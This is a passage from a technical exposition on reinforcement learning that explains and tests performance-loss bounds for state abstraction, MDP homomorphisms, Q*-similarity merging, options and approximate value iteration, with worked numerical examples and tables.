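Ferns and colleagues tested the metric on a grid of 25 cells with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The bound became looser as γ rose, but its curve had much the same shape as that of the actual error. They also tried a distance that, when comparing transitions, treats any two states that aren't exactly bisimilar as maximally different. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but at high γ it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything, while the Kantorovich version allowed intermediate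 groupings. The computation the Kantorovich version needs is a serious limitation, because it grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states. The method also requires the full model of the task that the designer was hoping to simplify.

### Matching actions as well as states

Bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it misses symmetries. On a square grid with the goal in the north-east corner, a cell below the diagonal may mirror a cell above it, so that going north from one corresponds to going east from the other. An MDP homomorphism is a map that merges states and translates the actions in each state, so that corresponding actions have the same reward and probabilities of reaching each group. To lift a policy, the agent looks up the abstract action and translates it back. If several ground actions correspond to it, Ravindran and Barto choose among them with equal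 probability.

An approximate homomorphism averages over matching pairs of states and actions, and the two-step bound holds with ε_R and ε_T measured after the translation. Ravindran and Barto's example is a room with four nearly symmetric quarters and a goal in the middle. Merging the quarters leaves one to solve. Where an obstacle blocks a spot in two of the four quarters, the abstract agent's attempt to enter that spot succeeds with probability one half. Moves in the real room are deterministic, so ε_T is 1 at such a spot and the bound is likely to be vacuous. The lifted policy may still be good if the best route avoids the spot. Ravindran and Barto note that the loss can be zero even when the match is inexact, because the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly.

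In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden extend the bisimulation metric by matching each action in one state with the most similar action in the other. The largest difference among these matches is the distance between the states. This distance is never larger than the plain bisimulation metric, and it still bounds the difference in optimal value. They tested it on a cross-shaped map with four arms of six cells and a reward at the centre. As they loosened the tolerance for merging states, the 25 states quickly collapsed into six or seven groups, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. The plain metric started by merging neighbouring cells, which can behave quite differently.

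Taylor and colleagues also claim that any policy for the merged task has nearly the same value once it is lifted, but this is false in general. Suppose two identical machines are in separate groups, and a policy runs the first and leaves the second idle. Two states that each lead to a different machine are at distance zero, so we can merge them. Under the lifted policy, the state that leads to the first machine is worth a great deal and the other is worth nothing, while the merged state is worth the average. Policies that are optimal in the merged task don't cause this problem, because they run both machines.

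### Delayed feedback

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) applies homomorphisms to agents that observe each state only after a delay of Δ steps. Such an agent can act optimally if it treats the last state it observed and the Δ actions it has taken since then as a single larger state. But there are |S||A|^Δ of these larger states, which is 102,400 for 100 states, four actions and a delay of five steps.

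If every action has a deterministic outcome, the agent can work out its current state from the last observation and the actions it has taken since. Any of these histories that lead to the same current state are therefore interchangeable. Merging them is an exact homomorphism that leaves at most |S| groups, or 100 in the example, with no loss of value.

When outcomes are random, a history only gives probabilities for the present state. Lee and colleagues then merge histories whose probabilities differ by at most ε, measured as half the L1 distance, and use Ravindran and Barto's theorem to bound the loss. The theorem's bound depends on the errors in both the rewards and the transitions of the merged task, but a small ε guarantees only that the reward errors are small. Suppose the delay is two steps and the agent has tossed a coin. Its next observation will reveal the result if it tossed the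 coin on the first of the two unobserved steps, but not if it tossed it on the second. Both histories give heads and tails equal probability now, so they can be merged with ε = 0. But after the next observation, the agent knows the result in only one case, so the two histories lead to entirely different groups. The L1 distance between their transition distributions is therefore 2, the largest possible.

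Lee and colleagues experiment on simulated robots with continuous states, for which they don't compute groups or errors. Their practical method trains one policy as if there were no delay and aligns the delayed agent's policy with it, which their theory justifies only for certain outcomes. The method had the highest average return of those compared in all six tasks with a delay of 20 steps, and in four of the six with delays of five and ten steps. At a delay of ten steps, random disturbances with a standard deviation of 10% of the largest possible action reduced its return by 16% to 35%, depending on the robot, and reduced one competing method's return by 11% to 31%.

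## What is lost when states with similar optimal action values are merged?

Bisimulation merges only states that behave alike, but an agent can choose well if it knows how good each action is. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task, while another gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on the next step. At γ = 0.9, both are worth 0.9. Merging them loses nothing, because the merged state is worth exactly 0.9 in the abstract task, whatever the weights. Yet their rewards and transitions differ so much that the previous section's two-step bound allows a loss of 99 if they are merged with equal weights.

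We can merge states whose optimal action values, Q*, are similar, even if their rewards and transitions differ. The agent then acts on slightly wrong values, so we first need to know how much return it can lose by doing so.

### Acting on approximate values

By 1994, some agents that used a neural network or another approximation in place of a table of values had performed well, but nobody in machine learning had ruled out that small errors might lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee introduced the field to a 1987 result by Bertsekas that rules this out, and tightened it slightly.

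Suppose an agent has an estimate Q̂ of every optimal action value, and no estimate is off by more than ε. In each state it picks the action with the highest estimate, which makes its policy "greedy". Let L be its largest value loss over all states, and let z be a state where that loss occurs. Write a for the best action in z and b for the one the agent picks. Since b has the higher estimate,

Q*(z, b) ≥ Q̂(z, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(z, a) − ε ≥ Q*(z, a) − 2ε

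So taking b today and acting optimally afterwards loses at most 2ε. The agent doesn't act optimally afterwards, but from tomorrow's state it loses at most L, or γL after discounting. Therefore L ≤ 2ε + γL, and

value loss ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

The daily choice between rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 reaches this bound. At γ = 0.99, the two actions have optimal values of 55 and 54.9, so errors of 0.05 can make them tie, and the agent can again lose 10.

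If the agent knows the rewards and transitions, it can store one value per state and choose actions by looking one step ahead. The errors then affect only the next state's value, so the bound is 2γε/(1−γ). If the rewards are also off by up to ε_R, Singh and Yee add 2ε_R/(1−γ) to the bound.

A designer can't measure ε directly, because that requires the optimal values, but can bound it by applying one Bellman update to the estimated state values. If no value changes by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1−γ), because the update is a contraction. Using this bound in place of ε adds another factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), to the loss bound. At γ = 0.99, a largest change of 0.001 guarantees a loss of no more than 19.8.

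Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail completely and still have a small discounted loss. If γ is 0.9 and a reward of 1 is 50 steps away, an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.005 in discounted value.

### From similar action values to a bound

Abel and colleagues merge two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. They build the abstract task from weighted averages, as before, and prove that the lifted policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)². Each of the proof's two parts contributes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

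The first part compares action values in the two tasks. Let D be the largest difference between Q*(s, a) and the optimal value of action a in the abstract state that contains s. The abstract value is a weighted average, over the states in the group, of today's reward plus the discounted abstract value of tomorrow's state. If we replace tomorrow's abstract value with the true one, the result changes by at most γD. What remains is the weighted average of Q* over the group, and this is within ε of Q* for each member. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

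D ≤ ε/(1−γ)

Abel and colleagues reach the same limit by considering an agent that spends T steps in the abstract task and then returns to the ground task. Each additional abstract step adds at most another discounted ε.

The second part is the greedy bound. An agent that acts greedily on a table of action values loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the table's largest error. The abstract task's action values have errors of at most ε/(1−γ), so the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)².

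The loss can be this large, as in the following task with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. It has three groups of two states, and the abstract task puts all of each group's weight on its first state.

| Group | First state (all the weight) | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A pays 0.59 and leads to Low's second state; B pays 0.41 and leads to High's second state | A pays 0.60, B pays 0.40, and the agent stays here |
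| Low | Pays 0.59 once and leads to Low's second state | Pays 0.60 forever |
| High | Pays 0.61 once and leads to High's second state | Pays 0.60 forever |

Within each group, each action's Q* values differ by at most 0.01. But the abstract task repeats the first state's reward forever, so Low seems worth 5.9 and High 6.1, although the second state of each is worth 6.0. In Choice, action A therefore seems worth 0.59 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.9, and B seems worth 0.41 + 0.9 × 6.1 = 5.9. An agent that breaks this tie by choosing B earns 4 from Choice's second state when it could have earned 6, a loss of 2, which equals the bound.

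This example shows both horizon factors. An error of 0.01 a day, repeated over an effective horizon of ten days, makes the values of Low and High wrong by 0.1. Those errors let the agent lose 0.2 a day, again over an effective horizon of ten days. The example depends on giving all the weight to states that the agent leaves immediately, and a better choice of weights can remove one of the factors.

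The bound reaches V_MAX when ε = (1−γ)/2. That is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.005 at γ = 0.99, where values can range up to 100. In the four-state factory, merging the two models gives these action values for a Worn machine:

| State | Q* for running | Q* for repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Worn A | 8.31 | 8.40 |
| Worn B | 8.50 | 8.30 |

The largest difference is 0.19, so the Q* bound is 39. This exceeds V_MAX, which is 10, and the actual loss is 0.38. The two-step bound for similar rewards and transitions was smaller, at 4.6. Neither bound is always better, since the example at the start of this section had a two-step bound of 99 and a Q* bound of zero.

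### Comparing shares instead of values

Abel and colleagues also analyse two ways of grouping states that compare each action's share of a total. The multinomial version divides Q*(s, a) by the sum of Q* over all actions in that state, and the Boltzmann version does the same with e^Q* in place of Q*. In both, two states can be merged if every action's share differs between them by at most ε.

Part of the appeal, for Abel and colleagues, is that the Boltzmann version could merge states whose values have similar ratios but different sizes. However, both theorems also assume that the two states' totals differ by at most some constant k times ε, which rules out many such merges unless k is large. The multinomial bound is

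2ε(|A|/(1−γ) + k)/(1−γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions. It has a third horizon factor because the total can be as large as |A|/(1−γ), so a small difference in shares can be a large difference in values. The Boltzmann bound has one more term, εk, inside the brackets.

The Boltzmann proof converts shares to values by replacing e^x with 1 + x. This approximation is accurate only when x is close to zero, but here x is Q*, which can be as large as V_MAX. At x = 10, e^x is about 22,000 while 1 + x is 11. The proof introduces symbols for the approximation errors but omits them from its final inequality, which is false without them.

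For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and three actions have Q* values of 0, 3 and 10 in one state and 3, 0 and 10 in another. The totals are equal, so k can be zero. The third action accounts for almost all of each total, so the shares differ by less than 0.0009. The inequality then implies that each action's value differs between the states by at most 0.026, but the first two actions' values differ by 3. The example therefore refutes a step in the proof. It doesn't refute the bound, because the third action is by far the best in both states, so merging them is harmless.

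### Merging states that share a best action

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) organises exact state abstractions into five types. The coarsest merges all states that have the same best action. The abstract task can still represent the optimal policy after this merge, but an agent that plans in the abstract task may not find it.

Suppose an agent chooses between two offices. Working is the best action in both, but the first pays 1 a day, while the second pays 0.1 a day plus a joining bonus of 0.01. Merging the offices makes them look equally good, so the agent chooses the second for its bonus. At γ = 0.9, it earns a discounted total of 0.91 instead of 9. The agent still acts optimally within either office, but merging them removed the information it needed to choose between them.

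One repair is to also require the states to agree on the value of their best action. Merging them is safe if they agree exactly. The weighted average of action values over the group then equals the common optimal value for the shared best action and can't be higher for any other action. The optimal values therefore still solve the Bellman equation of the abstract task, and the shared action is still optimal there.

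Small errors can break this guarantee, however. Suppose action A is worth 5 in two states, while B is worth 4.99 in the first and 0 in the second. If nearly all the weight is on the first state, an error of 0.02 elsewhere in the abstract task can make B look better than A. The agent then takes B in both states and loses 5 in the second. Q*-similarity forbids this merge because B's values differ by 4.99. Comparing every action's value ensures that any action the agent chooses by mistake is about equally good in every merged state.

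### Experiments in five small tasks

Abel and colleagues tested Q*-similarity in five small tasks with γ = 0.95, so V_MAX is 20. They solved each task exactly and then merged states greedily, adding states to a group as long as every action value stayed within ε. The resulting groups depend on the order of the states, so they randomised it and ran 200 trials per setting for the Taxi and Random tasks and 20 for the others. They weighted all states in a group equally.

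| Task | Description | Result as ε grows |
|---|---|---|
| NChain | Ten states in a row; the agent advances towards a reward of 1 or returns to the start for 0.2, and 20% of actions have the opposite effect | Fewer states, optimal behaviour kept |
| Upworld | A 10 × 4 grid with rewards only at the top | 40 states reduce to 10 without loss, even at ε = 0 |
| Minefield | A 10 × 4 grid with five mines and a 1% chance of slipping | Fewer states, almost no loss |
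| Taxi | 626 states; a taxi has to collect and deliver passengers | Full value up to about 0.025, then a collapse |
| Random | 100 states and three actions, each leading to one of two random states | Value falls smoothly |

Abel and colleagues use ε = 0.5 for some of their illustrations, including one of the Random task. At that value the bound is 400, twenty times V_MAX. The bound is already vacuous at ε = 0.025, so it can't explain why coarser groups worked well in several tasks.

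Taxi's value also starts to collapse at around 0.025, although the paper gives 0.02 in one passage. The match with the bound is a coincidence. If the agent receives only a single reward of at most 1, for completing the job, then for any ε above 0.00125 the bound is larger than the most the agent could lose.

Abel and colleagues attribute the collapse to Taxi having a goal. If merging states removes information the agent needs to reach that goal, the agent can't earn any reward. The Random task has many near-optimal policies, so an agent that loses some information can still find a good one.

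A two-state example shows the threshold. Suppose the agent has to go right in one state and then left in the next, where it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends. The wrong action leaves it where it is. At γ = 0.95, going left is worth 0.9025 in the first state and 1 in the second, and going right is worth 0.95 in both. When ε is below 0.0975, the two states stay separate and the agent loses nothing. At 0.0975 they can merge. The abstract agent then always goes left, because only that action ever produces a reward, so if it starts in the first state it stays there forever and never gets the reward.

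These experiments report value only from each task's initial state, while the theorem covers every state, so they may miss losses elsewhere. The method also needs Q* before it can merge any states, and an agent that has Q* has already solved the task. Abel and colleagues present the method as an illustration of how much compression is possible. They tested only this type of abstraction because their proofs reduce the other three to it, including the one based on similar rewards and transitions. Upworld, for instance, would compress equally well under bisimulation, since all states in a row have the same rewards and lead to the same rows.

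Even when Q* is known, finding the smallest set of groups is difficult because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. States with values 5.0 and 5.1 may be close enough to group, as may states with values 5.1 and 5.2, while 5.0 and 5.2 are too far apart. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning*, mention earlier proofs that such problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves them efficiently in general. They introduce a class of value-preserving abstractions in which the best one can be found efficiently. A simple way to avoid the difficulty is to group states when all their action values round to the same multiples of ε, because these groups can be read directly from the table.

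### Giving each group its own policies

So far, all states in a group have had to share one action. This causes the loss in the factory, where Worn A needs repairing and Worn B should keep running. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the restriction by replacing single actions with options. Each option starts in one group, follows its own policy there, and stops when the agent leaves the group. An option for Worn machines could repair Model A and run Model B. The agent would choose this option knowing only that the machine is Worn, because the option's policy can depend on the machine's model.

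The main theorem bounds the loss of the best policy that the agent can build from the available options. Suppose each group has an option that, from every state in the group, loses at most ε_Q if the agent behaves optimally after leaving the group. Then the best policy loses at most ε_Q/(1−γ) in total. The proof resembles that of the greedy bound. Each option loses at most ε_Q and lasts at least one step, so the next option's loss is multiplied by at most γ.

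The same argument gives a tighter bound if options last longer. With options of at least ten steps and γ = 0.99, the total is at most ε_Q/(1−0.99¹⁰), about 10.5ε_Q instead of 100ε_Q. *Realizable Abstractions*, a 2025 paper, also studies when an abstract task has a shorter effective horizon than the original.

The 2020 paper also gives a necessary condition. If the best combination of options loses at most η, then every state has at least one available option that loses at most η when followed by optimal behaviour. The sufficient condition has the same form but differs by a horizon factor. At γ = 0.99, any set of options that allows a loss of at most 0.1 must contain an option within 0.1 of optimal for each state, but having such an option for each group guarantees only a loss of at most 10.

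Two further conditions bound the loss by how closely an option imitates the optimal behaviour inside its group. One limits the error τ in the probability of leaving the group at any given state after any given number of steps. For tasks that pay 1 on reaching a goal, the loss is then at most τγ|S|/(1−γ)². With 100 states and γ = 0.95, this bound exceeds the entire payment, and is therefore vacuous, once τ exceeds about 0.00003. Comparing Q* directly avoids the factor |S| but requires more knowledge of the solution. The theorem's last condition limits how far the abstract task's rewards and transitions differ from the true ones, and it gives Ravindran and Barto's two-step bound.

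The bounds for the other three conditions don't depend on how similar the states in a group are. In a blog post with the same title, Abel (2020) concludes that the options alone determine how good a policy the agent can represent. The grouping still matters indirectly, because it determines how much of the task each option has to handle. He also acknowledges that the options depend on task knowledge that a learner often lacks.

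In five test tasks, options chosen for similar Q* could represent policies close to the optimum:

| Task | Optimal value | Best value with options |
|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Lava Maze | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Random | 76.12 | 72.12 |
| Hanoi | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Taxi | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The Four Rooms task shows that being able to represent a good policy doesn't make it easy to find. Abel and colleagues grouped the states in each room and gave each group one near-optimal option. A standard learning algorithm then found a near-optimal policy even with few samples, because it had only one option in each room. As they added options that move at random, the algorithm learned worse policies from the same number of samples, although the good option was still available. With only random options, it failed even with a million samples. In another test, they moved the goal far from the original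 goals, to places the options had not been built for, and the agent learned more slowly than one without options.

The distinction also means that the theorem doesn't cover planning in the abstract task. In the office example, the optimal policy was representable too, but the agent still didn't find it. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which planning in an abstract model with a given set of skills produces a policy as good as planning in the real task would.

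Abel and colleagues extend their result to hierarchies, in which groups are themselves grouped. With n levels, the loss is at most n(κ + ℓ), where κ limits the change in a policy's value between neighbouring levels and ℓ limits what the agent loses by having fewer policies at the next level. The bound therefore grows linearly with the number of levels. The theorem assumes that small values of κ and ℓ exist, which Abel and colleagues strongly suspect but do not prove for well-chosen groups and options.

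### Refining groups while learning

A learner without Q* can begin with coarse groups and split them where its estimates suggest a loss. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2026) does this on maps. Its algorithm starts with the whole map as one group, which it can divide into quarters and then into smaller quarters. It can also merge four quarters back into one group. The policy adapts faster than the groups, so it has nearly settled before they change.

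Their analysis separates two sources of error. Let ε_V be half the largest spread of optimal values within any group, which is the error of the best single value per group. Let δ be the largest amount, averaged over a group's states, that the agent would gain today by letting each state choose its own action. They prove that the abstract task's optimal values differ from the true ones by at most

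(2ε_V + δ)/(1−γ)

Guan and colleagues describe this as a bound on performance loss, but it limits the error in the estimated value, and the policy's actual loss can be much larger. Suppose there are two starting states, each with two doors. In the first, the left door leads to a job that pays 1 a day and the right door leads to nothing. In the second, the doors are swapped. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent starts in the first state 999 times out of 1,000. If it merges the two states with those weights, it always goes left and estimates its value at 8.991. The true optimum is 9 from either state, so the estimate is off by only 0.009. But the agent earns nothing from the second state, a loss of 9, even though the loss averaged over starting states, which the algorithm is designed to reduce, is only 0.009.

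Since δ depends on the unknown optimal values, the algorithm instead estimates the value of the best action in each group and in each of the group's four quarters. It splits the group if the best quarter's value exceeds the group's by at least 3(1−γ)λ, where λ is a penalty for each additional group. The factor is 3 because a split replaces one group with four, adding three. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 10, the required improvement is 0.3.

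This test can also split groups unnecessarily. A quarter nearer the goal has a higher value even if the best action is the same in all four, so a long straight corridor may end up in several pieces. The rule splits groups over differences in value as well as differences in the best action, but sharing an action loses value only when the best actions differ.

In simulated mazes, the algorithm still reduced the number of states considerably:

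| Maze | Penalty λ | Ground states | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | not stated | 64 | 28 |
| 16 × 16 | 10 | 256 | 34 |
| 16 × 16 | 5 | 256 | 55 |
| 32 × 32 | not stated | 1,024 | 232 |

The two 16 × 16 results are for the same maze. With the higher penalty, the agent ignored two narrow corridors and took longer routes, but with the lower penalty it used 21 more groups and found the shortcuts. In a separate grid-navigation test, agents reached the goal less than 60% of the time when their abstractions had fewer than a fifth as many groups as there were ground states.

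Learning the groups also takes time. On 40 random 16 × 16 grids, an ordinary agent without groups initially learned faster than an adaptive agent that started with a single group. The adaptive agent had a clear advantage when the goal moved and it could reuse its old groups, and on a 128 × 128 map of Martian terrain, where the ordinary agent struggled to learn a good policy. Guan and colleagues' algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best set of groups, because it considers only one split or merge at a time. It can miss an improvement that appears only after two successive splits, for example when a corridor is too narrow to show up in any of the first four quarters.

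## Why do the bounds grow loose over long horizons?

The value-loss bounds in the earlier sections contain one, two or three factors of 1/(1−γ). A bound with one factor stays a constant share of V_MAX, the most the agent can earn, because V_MAX also grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Each further factor multiplies that share by 1/(1−γ), so the share grows with the horizon. In the table, every error is 0.001.

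| Bound on value loss | Formula | Loss at γ = 0.99 | Share of V_MAX at γ = 0.9 | At 0.99 | At 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewards | 2ε_R/(1−γ) | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Acting on inaccurate Q* | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong transitions, usual form | γε_T/(1−γ)² | 9.9 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| Wrong transitions, twice Lobel and Parr's bound | see the simulation lemma | 9.4 | 0.9% | 9.4% | 67% |
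| Merging states with similar Q* | 2ε/(1−γ)² | 20 | 2% | 20% | 200% |
| Merging states with similar transitions, Jiang and colleagues | γε_T/(1−γ)³ | 990 | 9% | 990% | 99,900% |

Some of these factors describe losses that really happen, while others come only from the method of proof.

### Where each factor comes from

Reward errors can add up to a loss as large as the bound if they are consistently in the same direction. This happens in the daily choice between rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. At γ = 0.99, a constant error of 0.05 per step changes the discounted total by 5. Independent random errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 typically change the total of a single run by about 0.35 and don't change its expected value.

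Wrong transitions add a second factor because the agent drifts into the wrong states and can stay there. This factor is also real while the drift is small, but it stops growing once most of the probability has drifted. The usual form of the simulation lemma leaves out this limit, while Lobel and Parr's overlap argument includes it. A designer can limit the drift by planning with a smaller discount factor.

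Greedy action choice adds another factor, because an agent with inaccurate action values can repeat the same mistake each time it returns to a state. As with wrong rewards, a proof that compares whole policies avoids this factor when the agent has solved an approximate task exactly. Ravindran and Barto's two-step bound has only two factors, so the third power in the last row of the table is an artefact of the proof. However, when states are merged by Q* with arbitrary weights, the second factor is real, as the three-group example showed.

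The proofs also assume that the largest error occurs everywhere. This adds no power of 1/(1−γ), but it makes the error that those powers multiply larger. *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2007) describes a remedy by Munos for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of values. If each pass adds an error of at most ε to every entry, the standard long-run bound on the value loss is 2γε/(1−γ)². Munos replaces ε with √C times the root-mean-square error, where C is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the probability of moving to a given next state divided by that next state's weight in the average.

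Suppose there are 10,000 equally weighted states, and each pass makes an error of 1 in one state and no error in the others. The root-mean-square error is 0.01. If no action leads to any particular state with probability above 0.1%, C is at most 10, and the bound can use an error of √10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.032 instead of the worst-case error of 1. If actions are deterministic, C is 10,000 and the bound doesn't improve. Both factors of 1/(1−γ) remain in either case.

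### Weighting merged states by how often the agent visits them

When an agent merges states, a better choice of averaging weights can remove one of the factors. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) studies value iteration that stores one value per group of states. Each pass applies the Bellman equation to every ground state and replaces the results in each group with their weighted average. Once the values converge, the agent chooses actions by looking one step ahead from its ground state, so states in the same group can have different actions.

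With ε_V again standing for half the largest spread of optimal values within a group, let D be the largest error in the settled values. Averaging over a group moves an optimal value by at most 2ε_V, and the Bellman equation carries over at most γD from the next state. So D ≤ 2ε_V + γD, which gives D ≤ 2ε_V/(1−γ). Acting greedily on these values multiplies the error by up to 2γ/(1−γ), and therefore

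value loss ≤ 4γε_V/(1−γ)²

Van Roy works with costs and multiplies the loss by 1−γ to get a loss per step, whereas the formulas here give the total loss in rewards. He points out that ε_V itself doesn't grow with the horizon if the agent can get from any state to any other. The optimal values grow, but by nearly the same amount in every state, so the differences within a group stay bounded.

He proves that with equal weights, the loss can come arbitrarily close to this bound. The following version of his example uses γ = 0.9 and two groups, Red and Blue, each with one special state and thousands of ordinary ones.

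| State | Group | Reward and next state | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Red | 0.50, then Home again | 5.00 |
| Ordinary Red states | Red | 0.48, then Home | 4.98 |
| Fork | Blue | 0.50, then Home; or 0.14, then Fork again | 5.00 |
| Ordinary Blue states | Blue | 0.52, then Fork | 5.02 |

The spread within each group is 0.02, so ε_V is 0.01. With equal weights, the ordinary states determine the group values almost entirely. Red seems to give a reward of 0.48 at every step, for a value of 4.8, while Blue seems to give 0.52, for a value of 5.2. At Fork, going Home then has an estimated value of 0.50 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.82, and staying has an estimated value of 0.14 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.82. An agent that stays receives 1.4 in total instead of 5, and this loss of 3.6 equals the bound. At γ = 0.99, the agent would stay at Fork even if staying gave no reward, and would lose everything it could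 have received.

The ordinary states cause this loss even though the agent almost never visits them. Van Roy instead weights each state by the share of time the agent's own policy spends there in the long run. His version of the example adds a tiny chance of moving from Home to Fork, and of jumping to a random state, so the agent keeps visiting both groups. Home then has nearly all the weight in Red, and Fork has nearly all the weight in Blue. Both groups have an estimated value of about 5, and the agent correctly goes Home.

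With these weights, he proves that

average value loss ≤ 2γε_V/(1−γ)

where the average is over the states that the policy visits in the long run. At γ = 0.9, the bound for the example falls from 3.6 to 0.18. The proof relies on errors that cancel. Averaging within groups leaves the overall weighted average of the values unchanged. Because the weights match the policy's long-run behaviour, tomorrow's state has the same distribution as today's. The average estimated value v therefore satisfies v = r + γv, where r is the policy's average reward, and so it equals the policy's true average value, r/(1−γ). Individual estimates can still be wrong, but the agent can't be overoptimistic on average, so the errors don't go through the greedy step a second time.

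The new bound limits the average loss, whereas the old one limits the loss from every state. Van Roy argues that the two become comparable as γ approaches 1, because the long-run loss per step doesn't depend on the starting state. This independence holds only if the policy settles into the same set of states from every start. For example, if a corridor connects two rooms but the policy never leaves the room it starts in, it could do well in one room and badly in the other.

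The remedy also has a practical drawback. The weights depend on the policy, which depends on the values, which depend on the weights, and this circular problem may have no solution. Van Roy ensures that a solution exists by having the agent try every action some of the time. The bound then becomes (2γε_V + δ)/(1−γ), where δ limits the one-step loss from exploring. Exploring also keeps the agent visiting every state, which solves the problem of the two rooms. But he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find the solution. Temporal-difference learning, which updates a value after each step of experience, is one way to look for it, because an agent that learns from its own experience automatically weights states by how often it visits them. If a suitable version converges, which is not guaranteed, its policy satisfies the bound.

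### Rewards without discounting

Some tasks have no natural discount factor, and the designer cares only about the average reward per step. The bound for arbitrary weights is useless here, because it becomes infinite as γ approaches 1 even after division by the horizon. Van Roy's weighting leads to the first bound on performance loss for approximate value iteration with this objective:

loss per step ≤ 2ε_h + δ

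Here ε_h is half the largest difference in head start between states in the same group. A state's head start is the extra total reward from beginning there instead of in a reference state. In the example, ordinary Red states have a head start of −0.02 relative to Home, and ordinary Blue states have +0.02. So ε_h is 0.01, and the agent loses at most 0.02 per step plus the reward it loses by exploring.

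### Cycling through several policies

Another way to remove a factor is to stop the agent from repeating its latest mistake. Each pass of value iteration produces a policy that is greedy for the current values, and the agent normally keeps only the last one. Scherrer (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, measures the error in each pass by its range, the highest error minus the lowest. Only the range matters, as with reward errors, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the agent's choices. If the range is at most ε in every pass, the last policy's long-run loss is at most γε/(1−γ)².

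Scherrer shows that the loss can be this large. In one example, an agent moves down a long chain of numbered states, receiving a reward of 1 at each step, and continues to receive 1 per step after it reaches state 0. In the top state, the agent can also stay where it is for a reward of 0.01. With γ = 0.99, every state has an optimal value of 100, and value iteration starts from these values.

Let ε be 0.01. The first pass makes the value of state 1 too low by 0.01. The second pass carries 0.99 of that error up to state 2 and adds another 0.01, and each later pass does the same for the next state up the corridor. The state just below the top ends up looking worth about 99 instead of 100. For the agent in the top state, moving down then looks worth 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01, and staying looks worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.01. Because the two are tied, the agent may stay. If it does, it stays every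 day after that, because it applies the same policy each time, and it earns 1 in total instead of 100.

An agent that uses the latest policy on the first day and the previous pass's policy on the second would lose only 0.99. The earlier policy was chosen before the error reached the state below the top, so it moves the agent down, and the agent never returns to the top.

In general, an agent can cycle through the last m policies in reverse order, starting with the latest. Scherrer proves that its long-run loss is at most

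γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gives the following limits.

| Policies in the cycle | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 1.56 |
| All, as their number grows | 0.99 |

The method works because the final values are a good estimate of what the cycling agent earns. Each pass of value iteration built those values by applying its policy to the result of the previous pass, so the errors add up to at most one factor of the horizon. The algorithm never evaluates repeating the latest policy forever. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) gives the corresponding result for the largest error in each pass, which reduces 2γε/(1−γ)² to 2γε/(1−γ). It also gets the same reduction by adapting policy iteration, an algorithm that evaluates each policy before improving it.

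Scherrer concludes that finding a good cycling policy is slightly easier than evaluating a fixed policy, for which the error bound is ε/(1−γ). However, the comparison uses the range of the errors for the cycling policy and the largest error for the evaluation. If both bounds use the largest error, the cycling bound is nearly twice the evaluation bound when γ is close to 1.

Lesner and Scherrer (2013), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, prove that the bound for cycling through policies is also tight for any cycle length m. In their example, the bad action sends the agent m−1 states up the corridor instead of leaving it in place. The next m−1 policies bring it back down, and it arrives when the cycle returns to the policy with the mistake. The agent therefore incurs the loss from the mistake every m steps instead of every step.

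Cycling through policies requires extra memory. To get most of the benefit, an agent needs to store about 1/(1−γ) policies, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and keep track of its place in the cycle. Lesner and Scherrer point out that a designer could get a similar guarantee by pretending that the task ends after T steps and computing a separate policy for each step. This takes more memory than cycling, since at γ = 0.99 T must be about 620 before the ignored rewards are worth less than 0.2. None of the three papers tests cycling in an experiment.

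Cycling also can't help when the computation settles on a single policy, as it does in the example with Red and Blue states, because every policy in the cycle is then the same. In that case, as Scherrer noted in 2007, the standard bound already improves to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest amount by which the settled values fail to satisfy the Bellman equation. This bound has only one factor of the horizon, but in the example that factor multiplies an error of 0.38, at Fork, even though the optimal values within each group differ by only 0.02.

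### When nearby states behave similarly

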